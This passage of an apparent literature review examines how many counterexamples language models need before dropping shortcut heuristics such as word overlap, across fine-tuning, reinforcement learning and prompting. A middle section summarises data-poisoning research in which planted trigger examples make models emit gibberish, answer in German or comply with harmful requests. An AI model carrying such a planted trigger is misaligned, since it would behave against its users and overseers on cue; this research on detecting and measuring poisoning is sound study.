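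Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 20 tasks, each of which pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, for instance, training sentences labelled 1 have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contain "the", while those labelled 0 have neither feature, so a model can learn either rule. Each test sentence has only one of the two features, which shows which rule the model learned. The test sentences also come from different templates than the training sentences, so recognising a template doesn't help. In some runs, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training examples (10, 30 or 100) with sentences that fit only the linguistic rule.

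| Words of pre-training | When models began to favour the linguistic rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not even with 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Sometimes with none |

Individual tasks differ a lot from these overall tendencies. Most models did not rely on sentence length even without counterexamples, but they had a strong bias toward a rule based on capital letters. When the alternatives were capital letters and irregular past-tense verbs, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 counterexamples, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

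Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on tasks with no competing surface feature. Nearly all the models did well, including most of those with little pre-training, which struggled with only two of the four linguistic features. The researchers conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early but learn to rely on them over surface features much later.

This may still fit the idea that extractability determines what a model uses. Near-perfect accuracy shows that a model can learn a feature, but Voita and Titov showed with ELMo that accuracy can hide large differences in effort. A model pre-trained on a billion words may need far fewer bits to extract the main verb's form than one pre-trained on ten million, even if both eventually get every sentence right. Warstadt and colleagues didn't measure description length, so the question remains open. Either way, more pre-training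 reduced the number of counterexamples needed.

The thresholds from Warstadt and colleagues don't carry over to language inference. Their added examples included equal numbers of both kinds of counterexample, so counterexamples that made up 1% of all examples also made up 1% of those with the surface feature. That was enough for a model with just 10 million words of pre-training. BERT had far more pre-training, but it still followed the overlap heuristic, even though about 11% of MNLI's overlapping pairs contradict it. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is much harder than finding a verb's ending. Warstadt and colleagues make the same point about RoBERTa, and expect models to need more data before they prefer features that combine grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world.

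### Why a pre-trained feature costs less to use

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the effect of pre-training. It studies diagonal linear networks, which compute a weighted sum of the input features, as linear regression does, but build each coefficient from products of weights in two layers. When there are more input features than training examples, many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. The theory identifies which of these sets training will reach.

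The answer is the set with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty on each coefficient depends on pre-training. Let *b* be the coefficient an input had after pre-training and *c* the overall scale of the weights before it. When the two layers start out balanced and the second layer restarts at zero before fine-tuning, giving the input a new coefficient *z* costs

*q*(*z*) = (*a*/4) [1 − √(1 + 4*z*²/*a*²) + (2*z*/*a*) arcsinh(2*z*/*a*)], with *a* = 2*c*[1 + √(1 + *b*²/*c*²)].

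With *c* = 0.001, a value from the paper's simulations, the penalty for a fine-tuning coefficient of 1 is 2.95 if the input's pre-training coefficient was 0, 1.04 if it was 0.1, and 0.23 if it was 1. So when two features explain the fine-tuning data equally well, the network relies mostly on the one it already used in pre-training.

The strength of this preference depends on the initial weights, and Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes. A network may reuse its pre-trained features, look for a solution that needs few features, old or new, do neither, or compromise between the first two. They prove that a network can't get the full benefit of both reusing old features and needing few features. When the new task uses the same features as the old one, reuse gives lower error for the same amount of fine-tuning data. When the tasks share no features, a network that depends less on pre-training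 does better. Changing the corresponding weights in an image classifier also affected how well it learned a new pair of classes from few examples, as the theory suggests.

This fits Warstadt and colleagues' results well. Although the theory doesn't deal with counterexamples, it also suggests that the number of distinct ones would matter more than their share of the training data, if real models worked the same way. The network fits every training example exactly, so a single counterexample would rule out the pure heuristic however many examples supported it, and a second copy would change nothing. The network could still treat the first few counterexamples as exceptions and cover them with other simple features, until there were so many different ones that using the target feature was simpler. But the theory assumes random, independent inputs, with no spurious feature correlated with a target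 feature. Language models are also usually fine-tuned for only a few passes and needn't fit every example.

### Number, overall share or share among relevant cases

None of the experiments on heuristics shows which measure predicts best, because all three measures rise together in each experiment. Min and colleagues always added their inversions to the same corpus, Lovering and colleagues always started from 2,000 examples, and Warstadt and colleagues always used 10,000. Comparing separate experiments doesn't help much either. McCoy and colleagues' 30,000 HANS-like examples included ten times as many counterexamples as Min and colleagues' largest set, but the share of counterexamples among overlapping pairs was only slightly higher, at about 47% compared with 41%. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap cases was 100% with McCoy and colleagues' examples and 73% with Min and colleagues'. But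 McCoy and colleagues' examples came from the same templates as the test, which could by itself explain the difference.

The best evidence that the number of examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from research on data poisoning, where an attacker plants training examples that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model, 250 planted documents were enough to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were too few. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, success again depended on the number of planted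 examples and hardly at all on the amount of ordinary instruction data.

This result supports the number less clearly than it seems to, because the design held the third measure constant. For every harmful request with a trigger and a compliant answer, the fine-tuning data included one without a trigger and with a refusal. Planted examples therefore always made up half of the harmful requests, and the extra data consisted of harmless requests. The result shows that irrelevant examples don't dilute the effect, but it doesn't show whether relevant ones do.

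*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) varies the mix of planted and clean examples in the training set. The planted examples were number lists containing a trigger, meant to teach a model to answer in German. A model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German, but it started to when clean lists without the trigger were added. With the number of planted lists held fixed, adding more clean ones made the effect stronger. For a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of planted lists and almost vanished when every list was planted. The paper's explanation is that when every example contains the trigger, the model associates the behaviour with the task in general, and it needs examples without the trigger to learn that the trigger matters.

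So the number of examples alone can't predict the effect, at least for planted behaviour. The finding also matches McCoy and colleagues' result that BERT came to reject every passive when its training data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones. A counterexample's effect depends partly on the examples it contrasts with. However, planting a new behaviour differs from breaking an old heuristic. A trigger phrase is new to the model, so no earlier examples contradict the planted rule, whereas 2,158 MNLI pairs support the overlap heuristic.

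On this evidence, the share of all training data is the worst of the three measures, even though papers quote it most often. The share among relevant cases is the most informative for comparing sets aimed at the same heuristic, as long as the number of counterexamples is also reported. Neither share is useful for comparing different heuristics without some measure of extractability. For example, counterexamples were enough at 1% of relevant cases in Warstadt and colleagues' tasks, but not at 11% in MNLI.

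MNLI has enough data for an experiment that would separate the three. It would train BERT on four subsets:

| Training set | Counterexamples | Supporting pairs | Pairs without full overlap | Share of all pairs | Share of overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 900 | 99,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| More irrelevant data | 100 | 900 | 199,000 | 0.05% | 10% |
| Fewer supporting pairs | 100 | 300 | 99,600 | 0.1% | 25% |
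| Everything doubled | 200 | 1,800 | 198,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Each of the last three sets changes one measure and keeps the other two the same. If the overall share matters, the second set should do worse than the baseline. If the share among relevant cases matters, the third should do better, and if the number matters, the fourth should. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used a similar grid on a smaller question. It separately varied the numbers of maths answers with and without a stock phrase, and found that both numbers affected how often the model used the phrase.

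Doubling a training set also doubles the number of training steps, so the larger sets would need a control with the same number of steps as the baseline. A set containing each of the 100 counterexamples twice would show whether training requires more distinct examples or only more exposure to the same ones. The experiment would also need to include at least one easier heuristic, such as negation, because the answer may depend on how extractable the target feature is.

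## Counterexamples already in the data, model size and random variation

MNLI already contains a few hundred counterexamples to the overlap heuristic. BERT learned little from them in early experiments. Larger models and models with more pre-training learn much more from them, so adding counterexamples to this heuristic is less necessary than those experiments suggested. The benefit of any remedy is also hard to measure, because fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can produce very different scores on HANS.

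### Removing the counterexamples

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned several models on MNLI for 20 passes through the data and kept the version of each with the best ordinary score. On all of HANS, where guessing gives 50%, the smaller BERT averaged 62.5% and the larger one 71.4%. RoBERTa, which was pre-trained on ten times as much text, averaged 74.1% and 77.1% in the same two sizes. A BERT model without pre-training stayed at 50%.

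Tu and colleagues suspected that the better models were learning from MNLI's own counterexamples. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs with full overlap, while McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 261, probably because the two papers match words differently. To test this suspicion, Tu and colleagues ranked all non-entailed pairs by overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with those that overlapped most. When they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing equal numbers of random pairs did not lower the scores.

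They conclude that pre-training helps a model learn from patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data, but doesn't prepare it for patterns that are missing. The claim about missing patterns is well supported, but the one about rare patterns is less so, because the 6.4% of MNLI that was removed is about 25,000 pairs, over 30 times the 727 with full overlap. Most of the removed pairs overlapped only partly, and removing them also made high overlap a better sign of entailment in the remaining data.

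### Paraphrases and training on several tasks

Paraphrase detection, a second task, gives cleaner evidence. A model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and here too it can rely on shared words. Tu and colleagues trained models on 364,000 question pairs from Quora and tested them on PAWS, a challenge set with pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". BERT got 36% right and the best model 43%. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would have scored 72%, because only 28% of the test pairs are paraphrases.

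The Quora data contain 247 counterexamples of this kind, but the models evidently learned much less from them than from MNLI's. Tu and colleagues suggest that models need more examples for PAWS because its pairs are longer and more complex, averaging 21 words against 9 in HANS. When they fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from each set, the models soon reached 100% accuracy on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. HANS's thirty templates probably account for some of that difference.

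Training on several datasets at once helped in some cases. The datasets shared one pre-trained model, with a separate classifier for each. For MNLI, the additions were SNLI and two sets of paraphrase data, and for the Quora questions they were MNLI, SNLI and HANS. These are average accuracies in per cent:

| Model | HANS: one dataset | HANS: several | PAWS: one dataset | PAWS: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
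| BERT | 62.5 | 68.2 | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa | 74.1 | 72.8 | 42.6 | 51.7 |

RoBERTa gained nothing on HANS, perhaps because it had already learned well from MNLI's counterexamples. BERT's gain came almost entirely from lexical overlap cases, where accuracy rose from 76% to 90%. Its accuracy stayed at 53% on subsequence cases, which are rare among the 727 natural counterexamples.

Tu and colleagues then removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, 0.06% of its pairs, and repeated the joint training. BERT's accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, erasing most of the gain from the extra datasets. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. This result is much better evidence that a few hundred examples matter, since the counterexamples all had exactly matching words. Leaving out HANS lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, although half of its 30,000 examples contradict a very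 similar heuristic. The other datasets apparently helped BERT learn from the Quora counterexamples but couldn't replace them.

### Larger models and longer fine-tuning

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compared models after one and six passes through the training data. They measured reliance on overlap as accuracy where the heuristic is right minus accuracy where it is wrong. For the lexical overlap part of HANS, their median accuracies over six runs were as follows, with the average of the two labels added:

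| Model | Passes | Entailed | Not entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 1 | 97% | 4% | 50% |
| BERT, smaller | 6 | 62% | 44% | 53% |
| BERT, larger | 1 | 91% | 28% | 59% |
| BERT, larger | 6 | 83% | 68% | 75% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 1 | 99% | 10% | 55% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 6 | 98% | 77% | 87% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 1 | 100% | 81% | 91% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 6 | 100% | 92% | 96% |

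The smaller BERT improved by Bandel and colleagues' measure, with its gap falling from 94 points to 19. But its average accuracy rose by only about two points, so it mainly exchanged one kind of error for another. A still smaller BERT, with 11 million parameters, ended with 64% on entailed pairs and 35% on the others, which is about what a model would get by answering "entailment" at random 64% of the time. A model can therefore score better on this measure by guessing. For the larger BERT and both versions of RoBERTa, however, average accuracy also shows that size and longer training helped.

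Most of this improvement would not have shown up on an ordinary test. Between the first and sixth passes, the smaller RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy rose by about one point, while its accuracy on non-entailed overlap cases rose by 67 points. Tu and colleagues found the same delay with BERT. Its MNLI score levelled off after about three passes, but its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on non-entailed pairs with high overlap took more than 15 passes to approach zero. If training stops when the ordinary score levels off, the model will not have fully learned the counterexamples.

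Many of the augmentation experiments used short fine-tuning. The augmentation sets might have helped less if the models had trained long enough to learn from the counterexamples already in MNLI. Bandel and colleagues recommend using large, sufficiently trained models as baselines for any new remedy, and this evidence supports the recommendation.

Size also helped on their other two tasks. ELECTRA comes in versions with 14, 110 and 355 million parameters. After six passes through the training data, these correctly rejected 11%, 35% and 42% of the PAWS pairs that are not paraphrases. For reading comprehension, Bandel and colleagues had annotators rewrite questions to reuse more of a passage's words, producing 365 test questions. The three versions recognised 33%, 55% and 72% of the unanswerable questions, and all got about 90% of the answerable ones right. Longer training made almost no difference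 on this task. Bandel and colleagues think the models may have stopped using the heuristic before the end of the first pass.

They also looked in pre-training for the source of the advantage. They took 3,000 sentences from recent Wikipedia articles and used three GPT-2 models to select the most probable fifth and the least probable fifth. They then measured BERT's and RoBERTa's perplexity on each group. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the words better.

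| Model | Probable: smaller version | Probable: larger version | Improbable: smaller version | Improbable: larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.5 | 2.4 | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa | 2.4 | 2.2 | 14.1 | 9.4 |

Even before fine-tuning, the larger versions are clearly better on unusual sentences but only slightly better on ordinary ones. Bandel and colleagues suggest that the same ability lets larger models learn from rare counterexamples. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Easy sentences leave little room for improvement, and the experiment doesn't connect a model's perplexity to what it learns from any particular counterexample.

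### Examples that a weaker model forgets

If ordinary data already contain useful counterexamples, finding them and training on them again may take less work than writing new ones. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, do this without specifying a heuristic in advance. They call a training example forgettable if a model classifies it correctly at some point and wrongly later, or never classifies it correctly.

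Their procedure first trains a simple model for five passes and records its answers after each. One such model averages the word vectors of each sentence and ignores word order. Training it on MNLI yielded 63,390 forgettable examples, or 16% of the training set. BERT then trains for three passes on all of MNLI and three more, with smaller updates, on the forgettable examples alone.

The forgettable examples contradict the familiar cues more than the rest of the data does. In MNLI as a whole, word overlap is higher in entailed pairs than in other pairs, but among the forgettable examples it is lower. Words such as "not" and "never" appear in 32% of contradictions and 10% of other pairs in the full dataset, but in 10% of contradictions and 12% of other pairs among the forgettable examples.

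| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on all of MNLI | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Then on 63,390 random examples | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Then on 63,390 forgettable examples | 83.1% | 70.5% |

The random control rules out extra training as the explanation. The same method raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary Quora questions by about two points. It also helped the larger version of XLNet, a later pre-trained model, whose accuracy rose from 76% to 83% on HANS and from 48% to 65% on PAWS. A stronger model therefore doesn't automatically learn everything it could from the counterexamples in its data.

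Part of the gain on HANS may come from a change in the probability threshold BERT needs for the "entailment" label. Before the extra training, BERT could already separate entailed from non-entailed pairs to some extent, but only with a very high threshold. Afterwards, the usual threshold of one half worked best. This fits Min and colleagues' view that BERT contains information it doesn't use.

The method did not improve accuracy on several other challenge sets, including the stress tests and a set of MNLI pairs that are hard to label from the hypothesis alone. However, accuracy on that last set did rise, from 76.5% to 78.0%, when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues took the forgettable examples from a model that saw only hypotheses. So the choice of weak model largely determines which heuristic the method targets. Training on forgettable examples from the start gave only 68% accuracy on MNLI, compared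 with 80% for an equal number of random examples.

### A hundred runs of the same experiment

The hundred BERT runs that Min and colleagues used as their baseline differed only in random details of fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues found that MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, and that two runs gave the same label to 93% of the MNLI test pairs on average. On the non-entailed overlap cases in HANS, accuracy averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The MNLI scores are too close together to help much in choosing a run that does well on HANS.

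Many studies of counterexamples use about five runs per condition. If two conditions have *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> runs and each run varies with standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

*s*√(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>).

With *s* = 12 and five runs per method, the standard error of the difference is 7.6 points. Two identical training methods would then differ by more than 15 points about one time in twenty. A study that has to estimate *s* from its own ten runs needs a difference of about 17 points for significance at the usual level. The true improvement must be about 24 points for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Detecting a 10-point improvement with the same probability would take about 24 runs per method, and a 5-point improvement about 90. With one run per method, even a 30-point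 difference could be due to chance.

Applied to Min and colleagues' results on non-entailed overlap cases, the formula separates the solid findings from the doubtful ones:

| Comparison | Runs | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,215 inversions and no augmentation | 15 and 100 | 45 points | 3.3 |
| 101 inversions and no augmentation | 15 and 100 | 18 points | 3.3 |
| 1,215 shuffled examples and no augmentation | 5 and 100 | 7 points | 5.5 |
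| 405 inversions and 405 combined examples | 15 and 5 | 7 points | 6.2 |

The effect of inversion is far larger than chance would explain, even with 101 examples. The other two differences, including the apparent advantage of inversions over the combined set, could easily be noise.

Other parts of HANS vary much less. The standard deviation is about 2 points for non-entailed subsequence cases, 4 for non-entailed constituent cases and 1 for entailed overlap cases, so five runs per condition can detect changes of roughly 3, 6 and 1.5 points respectively. BERT's loss of 19 points on entailed overlap cases is therefore as well supported as its gain on the others.

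All of this assumes that a remedy leaves the spread unchanged, which may be wrong. In *UNMASK*, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap cases had a standard deviation of 10 points under ordinary training and 19 with the product of experts. The product of experts averaged 54% over three runs, so the standard error of that average is about 11 points. Patterns from simpler discovery methods gave about 40%, with a single random seed. The 14-point lead is therefore weak evidence that the paper's patterns are better.

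Scores also vary with the training set-up. The smaller BERT averaged 57% on the whole of HANS in the hundred runs, 62.5% in Tu and colleagues' experiment, and only 52% over ten runs in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), which followed the original settings. A remedy should therefore be compared with a baseline from the same study.

### Where the variation comes from

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many solutions fit MNLI about equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one training reaches. Later work on the same hundred models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the runs that did well on overlap cases and those that followed the heuristic lie in separate basins, regions of low training loss with higher loss between them.

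All hundred runs began from one pre-trained BERT, and McCoy, Min and Linzen expected even more variation if pre-training differed too. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) tested this with 278 small models on artificial geometry problems about cities. The models differed only in their starting weights and data order, and their final pre-training losses fell within a 5% band. After fine-tuning on a new task, their accuracy on combinations of cities missing from the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%. Repeating only the fine-tuning changed the results much less, except for models in the middle of the range.

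If language models behave similarly, five fine-tuning runs from one public BERT are weak evidence about how another BERT pre-trained in the same way would behave. Most of the experiments on counterexamples use a single pre-trained copy of each model.

Larger models can vary more between runs than smaller ones. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), 1,000 fine-tuning runs on a small paraphrase dataset had a standard deviation of 0.8 points for the smaller BERT and 2.2 for the larger. On HANS, Tu and colleagues found the reverse, with 3.4 points for the smaller and 0.6 for the larger, though from only five runs each.

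### Newer models on overlap tests

Large language models can judge sentence pairs from instructions alone, without fine-tuning on MNLI. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* gives these accuracies on HANS for models prompted without worked examples:

| Model | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 100% | 74% | 80% |
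| Gemini-Pro | 81% | 98% | 49% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 96% | 74% | 76% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13B | 99% | 42% | 6% | 1% |

GPT-4 no longer followed the lexical overlap heuristic, but it still wrongly accepted about a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence cases. Mistral's high scores on non-entailed pairs are weaker evidence that it avoided the heuristics, because it also rejected almost half of the entailed ones. Llama 2 behaved much like BERT. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on non-entailed constituent cases to 94% but lowered it on subsequence cases to 61%.

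The paper also reports that larger models relied more on shortcuts when they answered directly, the opposite of what Bandel and colleagues found with fine-tuning. The Llama 2 results are poor evidence for the paper's claim. The 7B version followed the heuristics less than the 13B version, but it got only 42% of ordinary MNLI pairs right, when guessing would give 33%. A model's errors reveal a heuristic only if the model can do the task fairly well.

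GPT-4o, a later model, scored 82% on all of HANS and 91% on MNLI in experiments by Min, Yang and Wein. Adding a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered the MNLI score to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model rejected more pairs of every kind. A model can thus score higher on HANS by rejecting more pairs, as BERT also could.

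Two other results are harder to interpret. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), OPT and OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters scored 50–57% on HANS after learning from only 32 SNLI examples. Most had barely learned the task, but one OPT model scored 83% on SNLI and only 57% on HANS. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to do worse on inference pairs with less word overlap. Those pairs also tended to be longer, so they may simply have been harder.

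The heuristic therefore persisted in some models much larger than BERT, mainly in its subsequence and constituent forms. These models are old by late-2026 standards, so the results don't show whether the strongest current models still make the same errors.

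## What holds when large language models are fine-tuned

Most experiments so far fine-tuned BERT or a similar model to choose between two or three labels. Large language models write whole responses, and their developers fine-tune them on many kinds of example at once. These models still seem to need fewer counterexamples when the target feature is easy to detect, and training on many cues can still help with new ones. But counterexamples often weaken a behaviour gradually instead of switching it off, and clean data sometimes make an unwanted rule stronger.

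### Labels and whole responses

A classifier's training loss depends only on its label. A generative model is trained to predict each successive word or part of a word, so the wording, length and format of a training response all affect what it learns. *Chunky Post-Training* notes that classification tasks usually have a well-defined target feature, whereas the data that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant show that a behaviour should occur without showing exactly when. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could do the sum, but something about the question triggered a rebuttal.

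Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, come close to comparing the two kinds of training directly. They fine-tuned six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, either to predict only a label or to predict the input text as well. In one task, the models decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the person's gender predicted the label in 95% of the training examples. In the other, they judged whether a maths solution was correct, and the spurious feature was an added sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. The test data reversed both associations.

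Each score below is the probability that a model ranks a random example of one label above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model that relied entirely on the reversed cue would score close to 0.

| Training data | Biographies: label only | Biographies: all text | Maths: label only | Maths: all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the spurious association | 0.378 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.062 |
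| Balanced | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.688 |

Models from both kinds of training followed the spurious feature, and balancing the data helped both. On this evidence, the basic finding also holds for generative training. But the models only had to output a single label in the test, so the results don't show what happens in longer responses.

### A frequency instead of a rule

*Chunky Post-Training* examines a stock phrase in the training data of Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1. The data include over 100,000 two-part maths problems whose answers end with "I hope it is correct", which is 93% of the problems in this format. The researchers fine-tuned models on varying numbers of these examples, with the phrase either left in or removed. Models fine-tuned on no examples with the phrase never used it. The other models used it more often as examples with the phrase increased, and less often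 as examples without it increased.

The finding about dose therefore carries over, but the counterexamples have a different effect. When BERT judges a pair with swapped subject and object, the two sentences contain everything it needs to get the label right. Nothing in a maths problem determines whether the answer should end with a polite phrase, so the model has no target feature to switch to and can only imitate how often the phrase appears in its data.

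An equation from Matton and colleagues helps to relate the two cases. They assume that, once the label is known, the cue is independent of the rest of the text. A model that fits the training probabilities exactly then gives label 1 these odds:

odds = (odds from the rest of the text) × *P*(cue | label 1) / *P*(cue | label 0).

Suppose the two labels are equally common and a fraction *c* of the examples with the cue are counterexamples. A misleading cue then divides the odds of the correct label by (1 − *c*)/*c*, which is 19 when *c* = 5%. The table shows the probability that such a model would give to the correct label.

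| Counterexamples among examples with the cue | Rest of the text makes the correct label 70% likely | Rest of the text makes it 99% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 11% | 84% |
| 20% | 37% | 96% |
| 50% | 70% | 99% |

When the rest of the text nearly settles the answer, a small share of counterexamples seems to be enough to stop the model from using the heuristic. If the text leaves the answer in doubt, the cue remains useful until counterexamples make up half of the relevant examples. For the stock phrase, the problem gives no information either way, so the model's output follows the mix of examples in the data. Real models don't fit their data this exactly, but the calculation suggests that no single share of counterexamples will work for every heuristic. It also suggests why extractability matters, since a model that can barely detect the target feature is left uncertain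 even when the text is clear to a person.

Another experiment in *Chunky Post-Training* is closer to the work on BERT because it has a target feature. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct the false premise of a question, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true premises in the same format too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the 250 examples reduced this error, and so did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. The models still rejected over 90% of the false premises in every condition, so they avoided the large drop in accuracy on the other label that BERT showed after training on inversions.

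The rest of the data also mattered. The 250 examples belong to a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to disagree with users when appropriate. Without that set, the model rejected fewer true premises in general, an effect that would be missed by counting only the examples in the same format.

All three sizes of Tülu 3 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), fine-tuned on the same examples, learned the unintended associations that the researchers measured, though the smallest was affected most consistently. Bandel and colleagues' finding that larger models are less misled by word overlap therefore doesn't simply extend to these associations. The two results may still be compatible, because MNLI contains counterexamples to the overlap heuristic that a larger model can learn from, while the Tülu data may contain few for these associations. Later training on preferred responses and with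 reinforcement learning strengthened some of the associations and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

### Extractability under reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model's responses are scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether Lovering and colleagues' results hold for this kind of training. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of film reviews. The model earned a high reward for positive text if the opening had the target feature, and for negative text if it didn't. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the scores.

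As in Lovering and colleagues' design, the counterexamples had only the spurious feature and made up as much as half of the training data. Higher relative extractability again means that the target feature is easier to detect relative to the spurious one.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed, as a share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even number of spaces in the opening | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
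| A high rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The article "a" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A dollar sign, placed second | A hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| A dollar sign, placed first | A hash sign | 1.58 | None |
| A dash at the start | An even number of spaces in the opening | 5.64 | None |

The last column shows the share of counterexamples in the training data at which GPT-2 earned a high reward on new openings with only the spurious feature. This share falls as relative extractability rises, as it did for classifiers. Cruz and colleagues also report a statistically significant positive correlation between relative extractability and reward when the training data had no counterexamples. The ordering in the table has no exceptions, but it rests on only six pairs of features, and Cruz and colleagues chose the two pairs involving spaces to be extreme. Results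 were similar with a larger GPT-2 and on a second task involving toxic text.

They also trained a small network from scratch to write rising or falling sequences of digits, using the same four target features as Lovering and colleagues. When counterexamples made up a tenth of the data, the network reached over 90% of the maximum reward on the easiest feature but never reached a high reward on the hardest, matching first and last digits. The order of difficulty was the same as in Lovering and colleagues' experiment but different from that in Jha and colleagues'.

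Reinforcement learning was less reliable than supervised fine-tuning when half of the examples were counterexamples and the target was the number of spaces. In that setting, GPT-2 earned much less reward on openings with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text regardless of the opening, which would be another case of replacing one error with another. For most pairs, it also failed on openings with only the target feature, which were absent from its training data. The researchers excluded runs that did badly on openings with neither feature, so the method was probably somewhat less reliable than the reported results suggest.

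Extractability therefore carries over to reinforcement learning in a small and now very old model. Later evidence from generative models is less direct. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) altered the answers in an instruction dataset and fine-tuned 23 models with up to 4 billion parameters on the result. When a quarter of the answers had their letters or words reversed, the models wrote reversed answers almost every time. Answers that contradicted the instructions were harder to teach. Even when every training example had one, the models gave such answers only about 70% of the time.

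This agrees with the idea that models can learn surface patterns from a smaller share of the training data than patterns of meaning. But Scaria and colleagues didn't measure extractability or test any share below 25%. Their result is also hard to reconcile with the stock-phrase result, where the output followed the proportions in the training data. If nothing in a question indicates whether to reverse the answer, a model that imitated those proportions would reverse it about a quarter of the time. Evidently, generative models don't always do this.

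### Counterexamples in a prompt

A user can also put labelled examples in a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sixteen examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, every entailed pair had full word overlap and no other pair did. They then tested the models on examples where the two features disagreed. The original GPT-3 followed word overlap instead of entailment in 70% of these MNLI pairs, while the version trained to follow instructions did so in 39%.

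They tried four ways of directing the models to the intended task. One was to replace half of the sixteen examples with ones where only the intended feature gave the right label. The table shows how often the models then followed the intended feature, averaged over toxicity classification, language inference and question answering.

| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
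|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% |
| Meaningful words as labels instead of 0 and 1 | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| An instruction describing the task | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| A short explanation after each example | 53.9% | 66.0% |
| Counterexamples as half of the examples | 52.4% | 68.5% |

When eight of the sixteen examples in the prompt were counterexamples, the original GPT-3 chose between the two features almost at random. For the instruction-trained version, describing the task worked slightly better than giving counterexamples. In fine-tuning, making half the examples counterexamples was enough for every fully pre-trained model that Lovering and colleagues tested. The tasks differ and eight examples are few, but counterexamples clearly had a weaker effect in these prompts than in fine-tuning.

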